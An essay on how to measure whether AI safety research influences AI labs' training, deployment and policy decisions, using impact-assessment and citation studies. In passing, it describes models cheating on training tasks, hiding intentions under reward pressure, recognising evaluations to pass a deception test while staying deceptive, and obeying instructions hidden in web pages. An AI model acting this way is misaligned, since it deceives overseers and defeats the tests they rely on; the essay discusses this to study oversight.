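# How to measure whether AI safety research changes what AI labs do

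## What it means for research to change a lab's decision

AI safety research is the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Researchers test models for dangerous abilities, look for signs that a model deceives its users or developers, and develop ways to train and supervise models so that they do what people intend. Some work at universities and non-profits, and many work at labs, the companies that build the most capable AI systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Most safety research can reduce harm only if a lab acts on it, and almost nobody has measured how often labs do.

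Medicine and science policy have a much older literature on the same problem, called research impact assessment. *Research impact* (Greenhalgh, Raftery and colleagues, 2016) drew on a search that had found more than 20 frameworks for measuring impact and 110 studies that applied them. It also collected competing definitions of "impact", which differ enough that the same event can count as a success under one definition and not count under another. Anyone measuring impact therefore needs to define the term before choosing a method.

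### The decisions and the documents

Safety researchers try to influence three kinds of decision. Training decisions determine how a lab makes a model, for example whether to stop a training run after the model starts cheating on its training tasks. Deployment decisions determine who may use the model and under what safeguards, for example whether to delay a release until a filter reliably blocks requests for help with biological weapons. Policy decisions set rules the company must follow across many models, for example that software must monitor every AI agent working inside the company.

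A lab's own staff use a model before the public does, so deployment starts inside the company. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, treats internal and external deployment separately, and for its Astra model OpenAI introduced a compulsory test of alignment (roughly, whether the model pursues the aims its developers intend) before wider internal use. Training decisions also have checkpoints. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that structured safety documentation should be in place before any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards, continues. One paper could therefore affect the same model at several points, or only at a point that outsiders don't see.

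Outsiders get most of what they know about labs' decisions from two kinds of public document. A system card accompanies a model and describes its tests, risks and safeguards. A frontier safety policy sets out which dangerous capabilities a lab tests for and what it does when it finds them. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of these policies in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies that had one. Nine of the twelve set capability thresholds, levels of ability that would require new safeguards. Eight stated conditions under which they would halt development.

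These policies are a good place to look for the influence of research, with two complications. First, they change often. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since September 2023, five of them from 2026. Second, some of the wording comes from legal requirements, so a new paragraph may reflect a statute more than any paper. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework, and OpenAI (2026) published a separate document to explain how its practices line up with the Californian and European rules.

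### Three imagined cases

Invented examples help us compare methods for measuring impact. Since the truth in each example is known, we can ask what an evaluator using each method would conclude.

In case A, an outside group publishes a paper showing that a lab's model obeys malicious instructions hidden in web pages. The lab's engineers read the paper and fix the flaw on 1 March. Without the paper, the lab's own testers would have found the flaw in a test they had already scheduled, and the lab would have fixed it on 1 May.

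In case B, a lab's leaders decide in January, for commercial reasons, to keep a model on the company's own servers so that nobody can download it. In March, an employee drafting the system card cites a paper on the dangers of downloadable models. Nobody involved in the decision had read the paper.

In case C, a training team plans to reward a model whenever its written reasoning looks harmless. A team member finds a paper reporting that this kind of reward taught a model to hide its intentions. They share it, and the team drops the plan. The lab publishes nothing about any of this.

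### Uptake, contribution and counterfactual difference

Uptake is a lab's use of a research result, whether or not the result affected the decision. All three cases involve uptake, because in each one somebody at the lab used the result, even if only by citing it.

Contribution is a stronger claim. It means that the research was one of the causes of what the lab did. Cases A and C meet this standard, but Case B does not, because the lab had made its decision two months before the paper played any part.

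The counterfactual difference is the gap between what the lab did (*y*₁) and what it would have done without the research (*y*₀). If the outcome is a quantity, such as a date, the difference is *y*₁ − *y*₀. If it is a yes or a no, the question is whether the two match. In case A, the fix came two months sooner. If the flaw let through 100 successful attacks a day, the paper prevented about 6,000 of them, all before 1 May. An evaluator who asks in April whether the paper made a difference should get a yes, but the paper does not make the model any safer in June. In case C, the difference is the whole training plan. This is the hardest of the three claims to support because nobody ever observes *y*₀.

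If a lab would have acted differently without a piece of research, the research made a counterfactual difference and so contributed to the decision. But research can also contribute without making a counterfactual difference. Suppose two groups publish the flaw in case A during the same week, and either paper would have been enough. Without one of them, the fix would still have arrived on 1 March, so each paper has a counterfactual difference of zero, even though together they brought the fix forward by two months. Now suppose the engineers needed both papers, one to find the flaw and one to repair it. Each paper then has a difference of two months, and an evaluator who adds them up reports four. The sum of the individual differences can therefore be smaller or larger than the joint difference, which soon becomes a problem for a funder who wants to rank papers by their effects.

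Contribution in turn implies uptake if the research reached the lab directly. A paper can also influence a lab through a regulator who reads it and writes a rule. The lab follows the rule without anyone there having read the paper, so a search for uptake at the lab would miss the paper's influence.

Impact evaluators also distinguish contribution from attribution, which credits a change to one particular piece of research. Attribution usually requires an assumption about how much of the change the research caused. Greenhalgh and colleagues describe a 2008 valuation of Australian health research that assumed research and development produced half of all health gains, and that Australian work made up 3.04 per cent of that half. The results were sensitive to the assumption of one half. Their review also cites an evaluation of British psychology projects, which found that impacts could seldom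 be attributed to one project with certainty and were easier to attribute to a researcher's whole body of work. Users had responded to the depth and credibility of that work over years. Something similar could plausibly happen at a lab, where a training team may act on a warning partly because the same group's earlier warnings were right.

### Kinds of use

Evaluators usually distinguish three ways of using research, with terms that go back to Carol Weiss, who studied how governments use social research. Instrumental use means that research feeds into a particular decision, as in cases A and C. Conceptual use means that it changes how people think about a problem. Symbolic use means that people cite it to justify what they had already decided, as in case B.

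Weiss herself distinguished seven models, according to *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization*, AcaWiki's summary of her 1979 article. Her problem-solving model corresponds to instrumental use, and her "enlightenment" model, in which general ideas gradually spread among informed people, corresponds to conceptual use. Symbolic use merges two models that she kept apart: the political one, in which people who have taken sides use research as ammunition, and the tactical one, in which an agency points to research to deflect criticism or borrow prestige. Merging them obscures Weiss's observation that research has a better chance of making a difference when partisans are ready to fight for it. If half of a lab's leadership wants to delay a release and a paper helps them win the argument, the paper contributed to the decision, even if they had firmly made up their minds beforehand. Case B is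 disqualified by its timing, not by its users' prior views.

Weiss thought that instrumental use was rare. She argued that a study could settle a decision only if many conditions held at once, including a well-defined decision, identifiable people with the authority to make it, clear and powerful findings, and delivery while those people were considering the issue. Single studies did sometimes have a direct effect, mostly on narrow, low-level decisions. Conaway, who has long worked to bring education research closer to policy, cites Weiss's earlier work to show that officials use research mainly to understand a problem. Greenhalgh and colleagues also report that conceptual and symbolic use are more common than instrumental use in policymaking generally.

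Labs may use research somewhat more directly than the ministries Weiss studied. A frontier safety policy sets out specific decisions and thresholds, and much safety research is about narrow engineering choices, the level at which she saw direct effects. But conceptual use probably matters a great deal at labs too, and methods that start from a decision and work backwards are poorly suited to measuring it. If a series of papers persuades a lab's staff that models can recognise when they are being tested, that idea will influence many later choices, and the staff may cite no paper for any of them.

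### Impact as a recorded occasion

LSE Public Policy Group's *Maximizing the Impacts of Your Research* (2011), a handbook for social scientists, avoids the causal difficulty by not making causal claims. It defines an impact as an "auditable occasion of influence", meaning a recorded instance of scholarship influencing another person or an organisation. The record might be a citation in a company document, the minutes of a meeting, a speech, a consultancy contract or a researcher's seat on an advisory committee. The handbook distinguishes impact from changes in what the organisation does and from improvements in society. It argues that organisational changes always have many causes, and that nobody could realistically verify a causal link between one piece of work and one of those changes with the knowledge available at the time.

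The definition lets two evaluators agree on a count, which is a major advantage, but applying it to the three cases gives an odd ranking.

| | Case A: earlier fix | Case B: citation after the fact | Case C: abandoned training plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of use | Instrumental | Symbolic | Instrumental |
| Uptake | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Contribution | Yes | No | Yes |
| Counterfactual difference | Two months | None | The lab would have gone ahead |
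| Recorded occasion of influence | Only if the lab credits the paper | Yes | Not in public |

The record is best for the paper that changed nothing and missing for the one that changed most. The handbook's partial remedy is to ask the users of research how much it contributed. An interviewer who found the right member of the training team could make case C auditable, but it is hard to know that there is anyone to interview.

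The group's pessimism about causal links may also be too general. They were thinking of social science's effects on whole economies, which thousands of other things also influence. A single decision by, say, six people at one company should be easier to trace. An investigator who could talk to those people and read their messages might well establish what moved them, but that access is hard to get.

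### Why labs are hard to observe

Outsiders can follow nearly every step by which research changes what hospitals do. Greenhalgh and colleagues describe a Canadian assessment of a large randomised trial of a breast cancer treatment. The assessment's findings suggested a direct link from the trial's publication to a change in clinical practice, and then to less illness and fewer deaths. An outsider could look up each of these steps. There are also many hospitals, and they adopt treatments at different times, so an evaluator can compare them. Government ministries are fewer and harder to observe, but they publish consultations and reports, and in many countries the law lets citizens request their records.

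Labs make most of their decisions in private. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's frontier safety policy from April 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees them. Outsiders may see the result when a model ships, but they do not ordinarily see the recommendation, the papers behind it or the options the leaders rejected. If a lab decides not to build something, as in case C, no model ships to show the result.

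Even specialist evaluators have mostly worked from outside the labs. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (September 2026) notes that third parties have mainly tested models through external interfaces before release, although the risks depend on how developers use and govern the models internally. Apollo Research complains in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testers often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before launch. Both organisations want evaluators to have something close to an employee's access.

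This has begun to change. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with four outside groups. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months inside the company. Their access will be limited, but they may explain the limits publicly. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's internal alignment tests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the pilots but argued that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. The bigger limitation for measuring research's influence is that Apollo and Transluce are there to study models and tests. Neither has set out to learn which research led the company to choose those tests,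 though people on site for months would almost certainly learn some of it.

A second obstacle is that labs employ many of the researchers whose influence we want to measure. In health research, the producers and the users are usually different people, and the Payback Framework, a stage-by-stage model of how research reaches practice, treats the points where the two groups meet as crucial. At a lab, one person may run the experiment, recommend the change, write the code and then publish the paper. Because the paper comes out after the decision, an evaluator who relies on publication dates will conclude that the research had no influence. It is also harder to tell what the lab would have done without the research. If managers commissioned a study because they already meant to act, then without that study they would probably have commissioned a different one. Studying only outside groups does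 not help much, because they often work jointly with labs, as Apollo has with OpenAI on testing training methods meant to prevent scheming.

If safety research also improves a lab's product, the lab has a commercial reason to adopt it, and will do so whether or not it cares about safety. Alignment researchers did some of the early work on training from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. This training also makes chatbots far more pleasant to use. In *We're Redwood Research, we do applied alignment research, AMA*, Buck (2021) expected that people who needed such methods for practical purposes would end up doing most of the research on them. Although wide adoption of such a technique is good evidence that labs took up the research, it is poor evidence that a safety argument persuaded them.

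### Pressure and inconvenience

Buck Shlegeris was then chief technology officer of Redwood Research, a non-profit that develops alignment techniques in the hope that labs will use them. In the same discussion he gave a simple model of when they do. A lab adopts a technique if the pressure on it to use sufficiently reliable techniques exceeds the inconvenience of using this one:

*P* > *I*

The pressure *P* can come from the lab's leaders, employees, investors, regulators or customers. The inconvenience *I* remains even when a technique is competitive, meaning that the resulting model performs as well and costs no more to train. The technique may require unfamiliar software. For example, Buck imagined a lab having to rewrite its training code in a less error-prone programming language that has none of the usual tools. The technique may also add complexity, demand work that the organisation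 is bad at, such as managing the people who label data, or require an independent team of critics whom managers have to take seriously.

He then gave three reasons a lab might not use a good technique. The lab might not care at all, which he thought unlikely for easy measures. It might care somewhat but find the technique too much trouble, and he saw applied research like Redwood's as mainly a way to prevent this. Or the technique might not be competitive, in which case even strong pressure might fail. He guessed that about 30 per cent of the existential risk from AI accidents came from situations where researchers had more or less solved the problem in time but the relevant labs did not use the solution.

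Research can act on either side of the inequality, so an evaluator can look for effects on both. A demonstration that AI models deceive their developers raises *P*, and a cheaper way to catch the deception lowers *I*. The inequality also explains why influence can stay invisible for years. Suppose *P* is 5 and *I* is 10, in arbitrary units. One paper lowers *I* to 6, and the lab changes nothing because *I* is still greater than *P*. The next paper lowers *I* to 4, and the lab adopts the technique. The second paper gets the citation, though the first lowered *I* by twice as much.

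Sometimes an event, rather than a paper, sharply raises *P*. OpenAI tightened its monitoring in August 2026, with a compute overhead of about 20 per cent according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites the Hugging Face breach and early evidence that a coming model might cross the company's critical threshold for cyberattack capability. Earlier research may still have made the monitoring possible by keeping *I* low enough for the lab to act when events raised *P*. A timeline of papers and decisions would not reveal that contribution.

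The model is hard to use for measurement because nobody has units for *P* or *I*. Inferring them from the outcome is circular, since the only evidence that the pressure was greater would be that the lab adopted the technique. Each side needs its own evidence, such as the engineering hours a method would take or a record of which employees had been asking for it. The model also has no term for profit. If a technique brings a commercial benefit *B*, the condition becomes *P* + *B* > *I*, and when *B* is larger than *I* a lab will adopt the technique even without safety pressure.

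### Uptake without benefit

Evidence that a paper changed a lab's decision doesn't show whether the change made anyone safer. Definitions of impact differ on whether it has to be beneficial. In 2014, the UK's Research Excellence Framework, the national assessment of university research, defined impact in terms of benefits to society, including the avoidance of harm. The LSE Public Policy Group left benefit out of its definition on purpose, because a finding can help to cure a disease or to build a weapon, and the researcher seldom controls which.

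Safety research has its own version of this risk because researchers do not fully agree on what will work. When someone asked how Redwood might prove useless, one of Buck's answers was that its projects would succeed but the techniques would not matter, and he called this a big risk. Adoption can even do harm. A lab that installs a new safeguard may feel justified in releasing a model it would otherwise have held back. If the safeguard is weaker than the lab believes, the public is worse off than if the paper had never appeared.

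A safety test can change a lab's decisions without making its models safer. A lab could adopt a published test for deception, delay a release because the model scored badly, retrain the model, and release it once the score improved. The paper behind the test would have changed both a training decision and a deployment decision. But if the model had only learned to recognise the test, the released version would be as deceptive as the old one, and its system card would show a better score.

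## Citations as evidence of use in medicine, policy and patents

The easiest way to check whether a paper influenced a decision is to look for it in the references of the document that announces the decision. Evaluators have done this for decades with government strategies, clinical guidelines and patents. A few have also compared the citations with better evidence, such as the full text of the document or the recollections of the people who did the work. These comparisons had mixed results, so they are worth reading before trying to count citations at an AI lab.

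### From a citation to an effect

An evaluator who treats a document's citation of a paper as evidence of influence infers that the people who made the decision knew about the paper in time, then that they used it, and then that it affected what they decided.

Any of these steps can fail. Case B fails at the first step because the leaders who made the decision had not read the paper. A team might also read a paper, disagree with it and cite it for completeness. Or it might borrow a test from a paper, run it, and still release the model on the date it had already planned.

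For research that reaches the decision-makers directly, the probabilities multiply. Let *C* mean that the document cites the paper, *K* that the decision-makers knew it in time, *U* that they used it, and *E* that it affected the decision. Then

*P*(*E* | *C*) = *P*(*K* | *C*) × *P*(*U* | *K*, *C*) × *P*(*E* | *U*, *C*)

An inference with several steps can be unreliable even when each step is likely to hold. If each of the three steps held 80 per cent of the time, only about half of all citations (0.8³ = 0.51) would indicate a real effect.

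Counting citations also assumes that research with no citations had no influence. Case C shows that this assumption can be false, because the paper stopped a training plan and no document mentions it. A count can therefore be wrong in two ways. It includes token citations, which formally refer to work that the text does not draw on, and it misses hidden citations, where the text uses research without formally referring to it.

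### Government policy documents

Newson, Rychetnik and colleagues (2018), in *Does citation matter?*, started with policy decisions, whereas most evaluators start with a research project and look for its effects. They tried to collect every document about preventing childhood obesity that the state government of New South Wales, Australia, produced between 2000 and 2015, including strategies, programme plans, tenders and parliamentary reports. They gathered 86 by starting with documents they knew, following up the ones those mentioned, searching archived websites, asking four current and former health officials what was missing, and requesting the rest from the ministry.

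| | Documents | Share of the 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Publicly available | 62 | 72% |
| Contained any references | 54 | 63% |
| Cited any obesity research | 40 | 47% |
| Cited peer-reviewed obesity research | 27 | 31% |
| Publicly available and cited peer-reviewed obesity research | 21 | 24% |

A program that searched public websites for references to journal articles could have found them in at most 21 of the 86 documents. It would probably have found them in fewer, because 22 of the 54 documents with references scattered them through footnotes and hyperlinks. The public documents were not a random sample, because papers about specific programmes were less often public than broad plans, although specific programmes are where one would most expect a particular study to matter. The 86 documents also leave out cabinet briefings and the minutes of internal meetings, which the researchers did not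 request and which were likely to be confidential.

The researchers then read the passages around the citations. Sometimes the influence was clear. According to the plan for Go4Fun, a programme for overweight children, its designers had adapted it from an existing evidence-based programme, and the plan cited the research on that programme. But the plan also cited a 1988 study for the claim that parents' involvement helps children to change their habits. The researchers could not tell whether that study had shaped the programme or someone had added it afterwards to support a sentence, and they usually faced this uncertainty. They also could not work out why eight documents had cited one paper on the consequences of childhood obesity rather than similar papers. They suspected that officials had carried some references over from earlier policy documents.

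They also found hidden citations. A request for tenders described promising results from randomised trials in New South Wales but gave no references for them. Other documents cited a review of the evidence but none of the studies in it, and some plans came out of workshops with researchers but never cited their work.

Research that officials had ordered was cited fairly widely. The documents cited 263 peer-reviewed publications and 94 that were not peer-reviewed, but more documents cited the second group (36, against 27). The state's health ministry or its local health districts had commissioned or funded almost all of the local research in that group. An evaluator who searched only for journal articles would have missed some of the most influential research in the collection. AI labs also order much of their own research and publish plenty of it as blog posts and technical reports.

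One person did all the coding, and the study covers one policy area in one state, so the 31 per cent figure may not hold exactly elsewhere. The study's main conclusion still seems safe. A citation showed that officials could get hold of a publication and found it relevant to what they were writing, but researchers would have to ask them whether it had influenced them.

### Databases of policy citations

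Two commercial services have automated the search. Altmetric tracks mentions of research outside academic journals, and Overton runs a searchable index of policy documents and their references. Both cover far more material than a team of readers could.

Murat, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy*, analysed about 17.5 million documents that Overton held in June 2025. Overton had identified references to scholarly work in 7.7 per cent of them, or about 1.3 million documents, and references to other policy documents in 10.6 per cent. The shares varied widely by country, language, subject, year and type of source. A low share may mean that a country's officials ignore research, that they do not cite their sources, or that the software handles their language poorly. So a researcher with twice as many policy citations as a researcher in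 another field has not necessarily had more influence.

The counts also depend on which organisations a service follows. Altmetric's *New policy sources* (2026) listed 17 sources added in October, including New Zealand's Ministry of Education, the Adam Smith Institute and the British insect charity Buglife. Adding sources can raise a paper's total even if nobody has made any new use of it. Altmetric describes its sources as government publications, policy institutes, advisory committees, research institutes and international development organisations. Companies are not on that list, so a safety researcher can learn something about think tanks and ministries from a high policy score, but very little about labs.

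Think tanks matter more to these totals than one might expect. Overton concedes on its blog that some of the documents it counts are arguably not policy, because think tanks don't make policy, and calls policy citations "one narrow measure of evidence use". It also notes that officials quite often cite a news story or blog post about research instead of the research itself. Evidence & Policy Blog's *Does public policy and administration research influence governance?* (2025) reported that think tanks produced fewer documents than governments, but that these were more closely related to academic research. One reason may be that government writers leave out academic references for the sake of clarity. If so, organisations that advise on policy include more references in their documents than those that decide it.

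Research can reach a ministry indirectly, when the ministry cites an international organisation's report that cites the papers. Information Matters published a study of AI-related policy documents that traced such paths and found international organisations acting as intermediaries. Following two links instead of one reveals some influence that direct citations miss, but each extra link may itself be a token citation.

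*Which kind of research papers influence policymaking*, an analysis of nearly 150,000 articles, found that the strongest predictor of citations in policy documents was the number of citations from other academics. Good research may attract both kinds of citation, but officials who need a reference may also choose the best-known paper on the subject. To the extent that they do, policy citations measure how well known a paper is among academics, which academic citations already measure.

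A citation also doesn't guarantee that anyone checked the work. Retraction Watch's *Paper mill studies get cited by clinical guidelines, policy docs and more* (2026) described an analysis of nearly 2,000 papers with at least one co-author from a network that investigators suspect of being a paper mill, an operation that mass-produces dubious studies. Policy documents, patents and clinical guidelines frequently cited these papers. The people who wrote those documents may have relied on bad evidence, or they may not have read it closely. Either way, the citation count becomes a less reliable measure of benefit.

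INGENIO, a Spanish research institute, is working with a Korean partner on a system that uses language models to classify Overton's citations by whether the research supports a decision, helps to frame a problem or serves as a general reference. This should be more informative than counting citations. But it will still depend on what officials chose to write down, and an official who cites a new paper to justify an old decision will usually write as though the paper came before the decision.

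### Clinical guidelines

Citation counting ought to work best on clinical guidelines, which advise doctors on how to diagnose and treat a condition. Guideline writers usually assess the evidence formally and list what they assessed. Newson and colleagues expected citations to be easier to link to impact in guidelines than in government strategies.

Hecht, Blümle and colleagues (2025), in *Investigator-initiated versus industry-sponsored trials*, looked for citations of 691 randomised trials in guidelines and tried to exclude those that didn't show the trial had been used. They counted a trial as having an impact only if a guideline's main text cited it, or cited a systematic review that included the trial in its findings. They did not count references in appendices or reviews that mentioned a trial only to explain why they had excluded it. Such mentions are common, since reviews included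 only 44 per cent of the trial articles they cited.

By this definition, 153 of the trials (22 per cent) had an impact on at least one guideline. That is 85 per cent of the trials with any link to a guideline, which made up 26 per cent of the total. Guidelines cited 112 of the 153 directly. A search for direct citations would miss the other 41, more than a quarter, which reached a guideline only through a review.

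In some of the study's cases, the cited trial almost certainly influenced the guidelines. One trial, which produced strong evidence against using a balloon pump for patients in shock after a heart attack, had an impact on 15 guidelines. But the study judges "impact" by where a citation appears, and a writer can put a token citation in the main text as easily as anywhere else. Only 29 per cent of the guidelines clearly linked their recommendations to the evidence behind them. In the others, readers have to guess how the citations relate to the recommendations.

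An evaluator can look beyond the reference list by comparing the guideline's wording with the research itself. Distel, Grimpe and colleagues tried this for diabetes in *Measuring the Innovation Impact of Scientific Research* (2021). Their software compared the meaning of passages in new guidelines with the results in published papers. Guidelines suited the experiment because the team could calibrate the software against their ordinary citations. The software found papers that the guideline writers had used but not cited, which the team called "hidden impact", and papers that they had cited but not used, which it called "legitimacy building". The team then took these cases to workshops with experts.

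The full study, by Distel, Grimpe and Poetz (2026) in *From evidence to impact*, found that hidden and token citations are both pervasive in diabetes guidelines but attach to different papers. Hidden citations were associated with greater impact on patients and the people who care for them, as rated by experts. Token citations were associated with greater scientific impact, measured by citations from other researchers. This pattern is worse for citation counting than random error would be. If writers forgot references at random, the papers with the most references would still tend to be the ones they used most. Here, the formal references are skewed towards papers that are famous among scientists and away from papers that help patients.

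Interviews with senior guideline writers suggested how this happens. They have to balance scientific rigour against what a clinic can manage, adapt advice to local conditions and deal with the politics of their organisations. Some prefer certain kinds of study, and some rely on experience. Such a writer might well take practical advice from a small local study but cite a large, famous trial for authority.

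Matching by meaning cannot establish which source the writers had read, because several papers may report the same result and a review may repeat it. This matters a great deal when crediting one team, but little when checking whether a line of research reached the clinic.

Even when guideline writers have clearly used a study, their recommendation may go beyond what it found. *Causal language jumps and non-alignments between clinical practice guidelines and original studies* (2026) compared diabetes guidelines with the studies they cited and found that the guidelines sometimes made stronger causal claims than the studies did. Such jumps are sometimes unavoidable, since doctors need advice before the evidence is complete. But when a study found only a correlation and the guideline recommends changing one factor to affect the other, something besides the study persuaded the writers.

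### The placebo patents

Patents offer a closer comparison to AI labs than medicine or policy does, because the people who might have used the research are engineers and scientists inside companies. A patent cites earlier patents and publications to show what is new about the invention. Economists had long treated these citations as evidence that knowledge had passed from one inventor to another, mostly without asking the inventors.

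Jaffe, Trajtenberg and Fogarty (2000) surveyed inventors for *The Meaning of Patent Citations*. Some companies were reluctant to let them speak to staff. In a shorter account, *Knowledge Spillovers and Patent Citations*, they recall that the idea for the survey came from a research manager who said he could not let them talk to his scientists, but could not stop them from writing to the addresses printed on the patents.

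Each inventor who had received an American patent in 1993 got the abstracts of three earlier patents and questions about how well they knew the work, when and how they had learned of it, and what they had gained from it. The questionnaire described all three as cited by the inventor's own patent, but only two were. The third was a "placebo", a patent from the same technology class and year as one of the cited ones that the inventor's patent had not cited.

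The placebo provides a baseline, which any survey about influence needs. Suppose inventors rate their familiarity with the patents they cited at an average of 2.5 out of 5. We can't tell from that average alone whether their familiarity is high, because people may give a 2 to anything that sounds like their field. Their ratings of the placebo show how much familiarity they report when there is no citation, and the difference between the two averages shows how much more they report when there is one.

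The economists also wrote to the inventors of the cited patents. They expected citing inventors to understate how much they had drawn on others' work and cited inventors to exaggerate their own influence, so that the truth would lie between the two sets of answers. They sent 1,306 questionnaires and received replies from 166 citing inventors and 214 cited ones.

Inventors rated their familiarity with the placebos, which were similar patents they had not cited, at the lowest possible level in more than 80 per cent of answers, and several wrote back to point out that they had never cited the patent. For patents they had cited, 28 per cent of the answers were a 4 or a 5. On a combined index of communication from 0 to 8, cited patents averaged 2.21 and placebos 0.53. Half of the cited patents, but only a tenth of the placebos, scored at least 5 on a scale from 2 to 10 for how closely the two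 inventions were related. A cited patent is therefore much more likely to be connected with the invention than a similar patent that was not cited.

Inferring a flow of knowledge from a patent citation is often a mistake. When a survey asked inventors four questions about the patents they had cited, roughly a quarter of the answers pointed to a fairly clear flow of knowledge, another quarter to a possible one, and about half to none. The main reason was that many inventors hadn't known of the cited work while they were developing their invention. Only about 38 per cent had learned of it before or during that time. Around a third learned of it when they had essentially finished, often while preparing the patent application, and a little under a third hadn't heard of it until they received the questionnaire. Patent attorneys and examiners can also add references, which the inventor may never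 look at.

About 60 per cent of inventors named a specific way in which the earlier invention had helped them, although only 38 per cent had known of it in time for it to help with the inventing. Some were probably overstating the help, but others meant help of a different kind. One wrote that the other patents "gave credibility to our idea" by making it look feasible to outsiders. This is symbolic use, and a question about benefits will count it together with help in the inventing itself.

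Citations in a lab's documents may be better evidence of use than citations in patents, because no outside examiner adds them. But the person who writes up a decision at a large company is often not the person who made it, and can inadvertently add references that didn't influence the decision, as a patent attorney can for an inventor.

### What patent citations leave out

Jaffe and colleagues could ask inventors only about real references, plus one fake reference each, so little can be learned from their survey about knowledge that companies used but never cited. Roach and Cohen (2012), in *Lens or Prism?*, examined that uncited knowledge as well. They used a 1994 survey in which managers of industrial research units estimated what share of their projects used public research, meaning work from universities, government laboratories and similar institutions. They then used company names and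 inventors' home addresses to match the units to patents their inventors applied for between 1991 and 1993. This gave them two separate measures of the use of public research for 676 units, one from the survey and one from the patents.

Their argument turns on a distinction between two kinds of error. Write *k* for the true flow of knowledge into a unit and *k*꜀ for the flow that its citations suggest. Then

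*k*꜀ = *k* + *γP* − *βX* + *v*

Here *X* is knowledge that reaches a company without anything to cite, and *β* is its weight in the true flow of knowledge. *P* is the habits and strategies that change how much a company cites without changing how much it uses, and *γ* is the strength of their effect. The last term, *v*, is random noise. Most economists had assumed that *v* was the only source of error in citations, and averaging over more patents reduces it. More data does not reduce the effect of *X*, which Roach and Cohen called "errors of omission", or that of *P*, which they called "errors of commission".

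Managers who rated consulting, contract research and joint projects with academics as important sources reported using more public research, but their units' patents did not cite more of it. Patent citations did reflect the use of published science to some extent. Units that got ideas for new projects from public research made about 21 per cent more references to papers and other non-patent documents. Citations did not reflect whether public research had helped a unit finish existing projects, which managers had reported to be at least as important. They also largely omitted knowledge that companies used in their own basic research, probably because basic research produces fewer patents.

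The clearest source of errors of commission was a company's general habit of citing. Units one standard deviation above average in the number of other references they put in a patent made about 70 per cent more non-patent references to public research, but their managers reported no greater use of it. Companies that relied more on secrecy to protect their inventions made about 12 per cent fewer such references per standard deviation, again with no difference in reported use. Units with more PhDs cited more public research than their managers' answers would predict. Scientists may keep the academic habit of citing generously, or they may know better than their managers where an idea came from.

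References added by lawyers and examiners do not fully explain the mismatch between patent citations and managers' reports. Roach and Cohen repeated part of the analysis on patents from 2001, for which the patent office had recorded who added each reference, and removed those added by examiners. The remaining citations to other patents matched the managers' reports no better than before. References to papers and conference proceedings matched the reports better than citations to patents did throughout, which is mildly encouraging for AI safety, where most research is published as papers.

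To see how much the omissions mattered, the two economists built a simple model of how well each unit innovated, judged by its patents and how often later patents cited them. They split reported use of public research into the part that citations could predict and the part left over. Both parts were associated with better innovation, by roughly similar amounts. An analyst who relied on citations alone would have seen only the first part and might have underestimated the effect of public research "perhaps by half". This estimate is an illustration from one model, and the managers' answers were rough because they chose from only five broad bands. The errors of commission made little difference to the result.

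At an AI lab, citations could easily miss a larger share of the research that gets used. Ideas also reach labs when a lab hires the researcher, when an outside group tests a model under a confidentiality agreement, or when former colleagues talk over lunch.

### The case for counting anyway

Citations are easy to collect, and they cover organisations that would never answer a questionnaire. They are recorded when a document is written, so they don't depend on an inventor's memory years later. They also come from potential users of the research, whereas researchers asked to describe their own impact have reasons to overstate it.

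The surveys that made citations look like poor evidence are noisy themselves. In Jaffe and colleagues' inventor survey, both the citing and the cited inventor replied about the same link in 72 cases, and their answers about communication correlated at only about 0.25. If both sets of answers are equally noisy, even a perfect measure of knowledge flow would correlate with either of them at no more than √0.25, or 0.5. Roach and Cohen asked managers a different question, but errors in the managers' answers probably explain some of the mismatch between those answers and the patents.

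The best argument for citations is that they are much more reliable in aggregate. When Roach and Cohen averaged over whole industries, the share of patents that cited public research correlated with managers' reports at 0.87, and biotechnology ranked highest on both measures. For individual firms, the correlations between the survey and various citation measures were only 0.14 to 0.23. Squaring these correlations shows that the survey and citation measures share about three-quarters of their variation across industries, but at most about 5 per cent across firms. Jaffe and colleagues likewise concluded that economists could use citations to compare regions or types of organisation, though any single citation might mean nothing.

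Sample size explains part of this. Suppose half of all citations reflect real use, and someone estimates that share by checking a sample. With 1,000 citations, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000), or 1.6 percentage points. With ten, it is 16 points. A researcher who wants to know whether a lab's only citation of her paper reflects real use has a sample of one citation.

Counts of citations received are also some evidence of importance. Patents whose inventors rated them one point higher on a five-point scale of technological significance had received about 8 per cent more citations, after controlling for field, year and number of claims. The figure for economic ratings was almost the same. The relationship is weak, so only a very large difference in citations between two papers would be good evidence of which one mattered more.

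Large samples probably can't help much in studying AI labs, because there are few labs and most questions about influence concern one of them or a comparison between two. Roach and Cohen found citations weakest at that level. Differences in citation habits would also overwhelm the comparison. If one lab's staff cite 100 papers and used 20 of them, and another's cite 40 and used 30, the first lab looks two and a half times as receptive to research even though it is less receptive.

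An investigator can still use a citation as a starting point. Newson and colleagues recommended automated searches for roughly this purpose, so that researchers could find documents that mention their work and then ask what part it had played. For a safety researcher, a reference in a lab's document gives a date, a topic and perhaps a list of contributors to write to. Investigators need another method to find uses that were never cited.

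## Tracing research through the documents AI labs publish

Several researchers have counted how much safety research AI labs publish. Those counts measure output, but a lab can publish a hundred papers without changing how it trains a model. An investigator who wants to know whether labs use the research has to look for traces of it in the documents where labs describe their models.

### Counts of safety publications

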